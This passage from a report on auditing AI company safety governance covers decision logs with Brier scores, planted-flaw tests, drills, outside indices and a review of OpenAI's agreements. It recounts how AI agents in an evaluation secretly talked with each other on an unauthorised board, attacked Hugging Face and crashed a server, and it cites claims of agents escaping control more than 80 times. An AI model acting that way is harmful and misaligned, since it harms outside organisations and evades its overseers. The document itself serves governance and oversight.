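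A committee that never objects may be idle, or it may have made staff so careful that bad proposals rarely reach it. Suppose it approves 20 proposals in a row. If a fifth of all proposals had serious flaws, the chance that all 20 were sound would be only 1 per cent (0.8²⁰), so the committee would probably have missed something. But if staff expect hard questions and only 3 per cent of their proposals are flawed, the chance is 54 per cent. An idle committee would always approve all 20, so this record is less than twice as likely from an idle committee as from one that has made its staff this careful.

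### Keeping score of decisions

A decision log is a record that a group completes before it acts. Each entry contains the proposal, the alternatives, the main evidence and each member's probability estimates for certain events. Nobody may edit an entry afterwards. If the events are specific and have a deadline, someone can later score the estimates.

The usual measure is the one from forecasting tournaments, the Brier score, averaged over all the forecasts:

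Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a head of risk made three forecasts about the first three months after a release:

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users get around the main safeguard | 20% | No | 0.04 |
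| Staff have to tighten a usage limit | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The model enters a computer system it should not | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

Her score is 0.94 / 3, or 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50 per cent every time. Nearly all her error came from the last forecast. If she had put that risk at 30 per cent, she would have scored 0.21.

Three forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster. Someone who always says 80 per cent, and for whom 80 per cent of the events do happen, will have an average Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.16 in the long run, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50 per cent. Over 30 forecasts, luck typically moves the first person's average by about 0.04, so 30 is roughly the minimum for telling the two apart. A company with ten major releases a year and three forecasts on each would need a year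 to collect that many.

The score is also nearly useless for judging forecasts of catastrophes. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening, a director who calls it impossible can expect a score of 0.0100, and one who correctly says 1 per cent can expect 0.0099. The log should therefore cover near misses and smaller failures, which happen often enough to expose overconfidence. It should also include questions that will be answered even if the committee refuses a release, such as whether a second team of testers will break the safeguards. Someone other than the forecasters should choose the questions, and bonuses should not depend on the scores, or people will ask for easy questions.

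A board can also use a log to study overruled advice. When a chief executive rejects the safety advisers' recommendation, both sides can write down a probability and their reasons. If the advisers' probabilities turn out to be closer in four cases out of five, the board should ask why the chief executive keeps overruling them, although the advisers would do at least that well about 19 per cent of the time if both sides were equally good forecasters. If the chief executive never overrules anyone, the advisers may have learned to recommend what the chief executive wants. Their first drafts would help show whether this has happened.

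### Counting changes and timing bad news

The company should count the releases that the committee changed, delayed or halted, and also the proposals that staff withdrew before the meeting. Withdrawals are the best sign that a committee that rarely intervenes is deterring bad proposals. None of these figures should become a target, because a committee can easily raise its share of changed proposals by asking for trivial changes.

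A more direct test is to plant a serious flaw in a proposal and give it to the committee. Suppose a careful committee would notice the flaw 80 per cent of the time and an idle one 10 per cent of the time. The idle committee is then 4.5 times as likely to miss it, which makes one planted flaw better evidence than 20 clean approvals. In 2015, according to leaked results, undercover testers got fake weapons and bombs past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those screeners confiscated things from real passengers every day, so a count of confiscations would not have revealed the problem. The head of internal audit could run such a test once a year, and would have to reveal the flaw before anyone acted on the approval.

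Measuring how long an incident takes to reach the board is also useful, but the result depends on which event counts as the start. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, largely from the company's own disclosures. The agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board since 12 May 2026, and one team noticed some of this that month without understanding its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

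OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, ten weeks after the first messages and 24 days after staff had connected the activity to the evaluation. The delay would look short if OpenAI measured it only from when somebody realised that its own models were responsible. A company should therefore record the time of the earliest trace that investigators later find, the time an employee first noticed something, and the time a member of the safety committee heard about it. The public does not know when a committee member heard about this incident.

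### Running a drill

A drill tests these arrangements with an invented incident. Suppose the head of audit plans a drill for a Saturday night and tells only a director and the head of security. The engineer on call receives a report that a model under test has logged in to a hospital's server. An observer notes when the engineer halts the model, when the head of risk and the safety committee each hear about it, and who drafts the warning to the hospital. The observer steps in before anyone sends the warning or cuts off a customer.

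Later drills can be harder. For example, the chief executive might be on a flight, or the one alarming fact might be on page 90 of a reassuring report. Staff should know that drills happen, but not when, since people who expect one will keep their phones beside them. A few successes don't prove much, because a procedure that works only 80 per cent of the time would still pass four drills in a row 41 per cent of the time. If the company never fails a drill, it should make the next one harder.

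### What outsiders can check

Outsiders usually cannot read a decision log or watch a drill, but they can compare a company's promises with its charter, published reports and court records. A mission statement is a poor guide to how a company is governed. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, observes that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, and quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Of these three, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a foundation or trust to hold them to that claim.

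Some checks only require finding out whether a promised document exists. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control.

The broadest regular comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades.

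The index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four companies, including xAI, failed. The recommendations are more useful than the grades. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of executives.

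Only one of the four governance indicators concerns company structure, and the other three concern whistleblowing. Each expert grades the area as a whole and chooses how much weight to give each indicator, so the B is not a grade for Anthropic's trust. The institute keeps individual grades confidential. OpenAI's overall score is 0.27 points above Google DeepMind's, a gap that a single expert could create by placing the two companies about two letter grades apart. Companies can also score higher on some indicators by cooperating with the institute, such as by answering its survey. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's share sale. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

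Reviewers who rely on a company's description of itself can also get basic facts wrong. In summer 2025, an evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute listed xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation, more than a year after xAI had given up that status. The institute corrected the mistake in a later sheet, citing Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and noted that xAI had still claimed the status in court in May 2025. A reviewer should get the current charter from the state where the company is registered.

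### OpenAI's record against its agreements

Staff of that legal group and of Encode wrote the Not For Private Gain review, which compares OpenAI's conduct with 20 terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured in 2025. The coalition calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", so its verdict is likely to be critical. But in November 2025 it had already announced five indicators that it would track over the following year, which made it harder to choose tests to suit the result.

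| Verdict in September 2026 | Terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The safety committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | OpenAI publishes an annual report on its mission |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety questions |

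The coalition does not claim in its review to have proved an outright breach. It mostly had no public evidence either way on the eight terms in the second row, which shows how little outsiders can verify even when a company has signed a detailed agreement.

Its best-supported criticism concerns OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached a Critical threshold. By September 2026 it had designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, but the framework still dated from April 2025 and contained no specific safeguards for such a model, as anyone can check by reading it. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework.

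The coalition's evidence that directors may have put profit before safety is weaker. It is mainly the Hugging Face attack, but directors who thought only of the mission could also have misjudged the risk. The decision to continue the evaluation after 27 June is evidence of a poor process among employees. The coalition does not know whether anyone told the safety committee, which minutes and messages would settle.

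The review also found no public sign that the OpenAI Foundation had staff devoted to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation may be borrowing staff from the company under an unpublished services agreement, so the committee may not be working alone.

The review's criticism that OpenAI had not yet appointed a second director to sit only on the Foundation's board soon went out of date. OpenAI had a year to do so from its restructuring, which *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced on 28 October 2025. Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met the requirement about seven weeks early, because the OpenAI Foundation gave him no vote on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical web page from October, accepts that the appointment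 met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

The critics have a point about the overlap. OpenAI's *Our structure* said that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. OpenAI recruited a new person instead, so nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. If an existing director had moved, the number would have fallen to eight.

OpenAI has defended its handling of the Hugging Face attack in reply to the November lawsuit by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he cited a technical report, a separate independent report, warnings to affected organisations and stronger safeguards, and said every major AI lab had found the same problem.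 This is a reasonable account of what OpenAI did after the attack, but it does not answer the coalition's question about what the safety committee knew beforehand.

Even a state with legal powers may struggle to find out whether a company's decision-making structure works. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each incident was. A company that looks harder for such incidents will also find more.

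### Signs that a structure exists only on paper

Directors can ask for everything in the right-hand column below. Outsiders can check the framework and the charter themselves, and can press the company, a regulator or a court for the rest.

| Sign | Document or question that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The committee approves everything, and staff never withdraw a proposal | First drafts of proposals, and the result of a test with a planted flaw |
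| Directors are always confident and never learn from mistakes | The decision log, with Brier scores for at least 30 forecasts |
| The committee learns about incidents from the news | The times of the first trace, the first employee's report and the first message to the committee |
| The chief executive overrules advisers without explaining why | The written reasons for each case, with both sides' forecasts |
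| The committee depends on the managers it oversees | "Who works only for you, and who decides their pay?" |
| Nobody knows which decisions need the committee's approval | The contract's definition of "safety and security" |
| The company has outgrown its safety framework | The date of the last revision, and the safeguards it sets for the most capable current model |
| Nobody can use the power to halt a model at night | The record of the last unannounced drill |
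| Directors vote on contracts with companies they partly own | The register of interests, and minutes that record who left the room |
| The company claims a legal status it has given up | The current charter, from the state registry |
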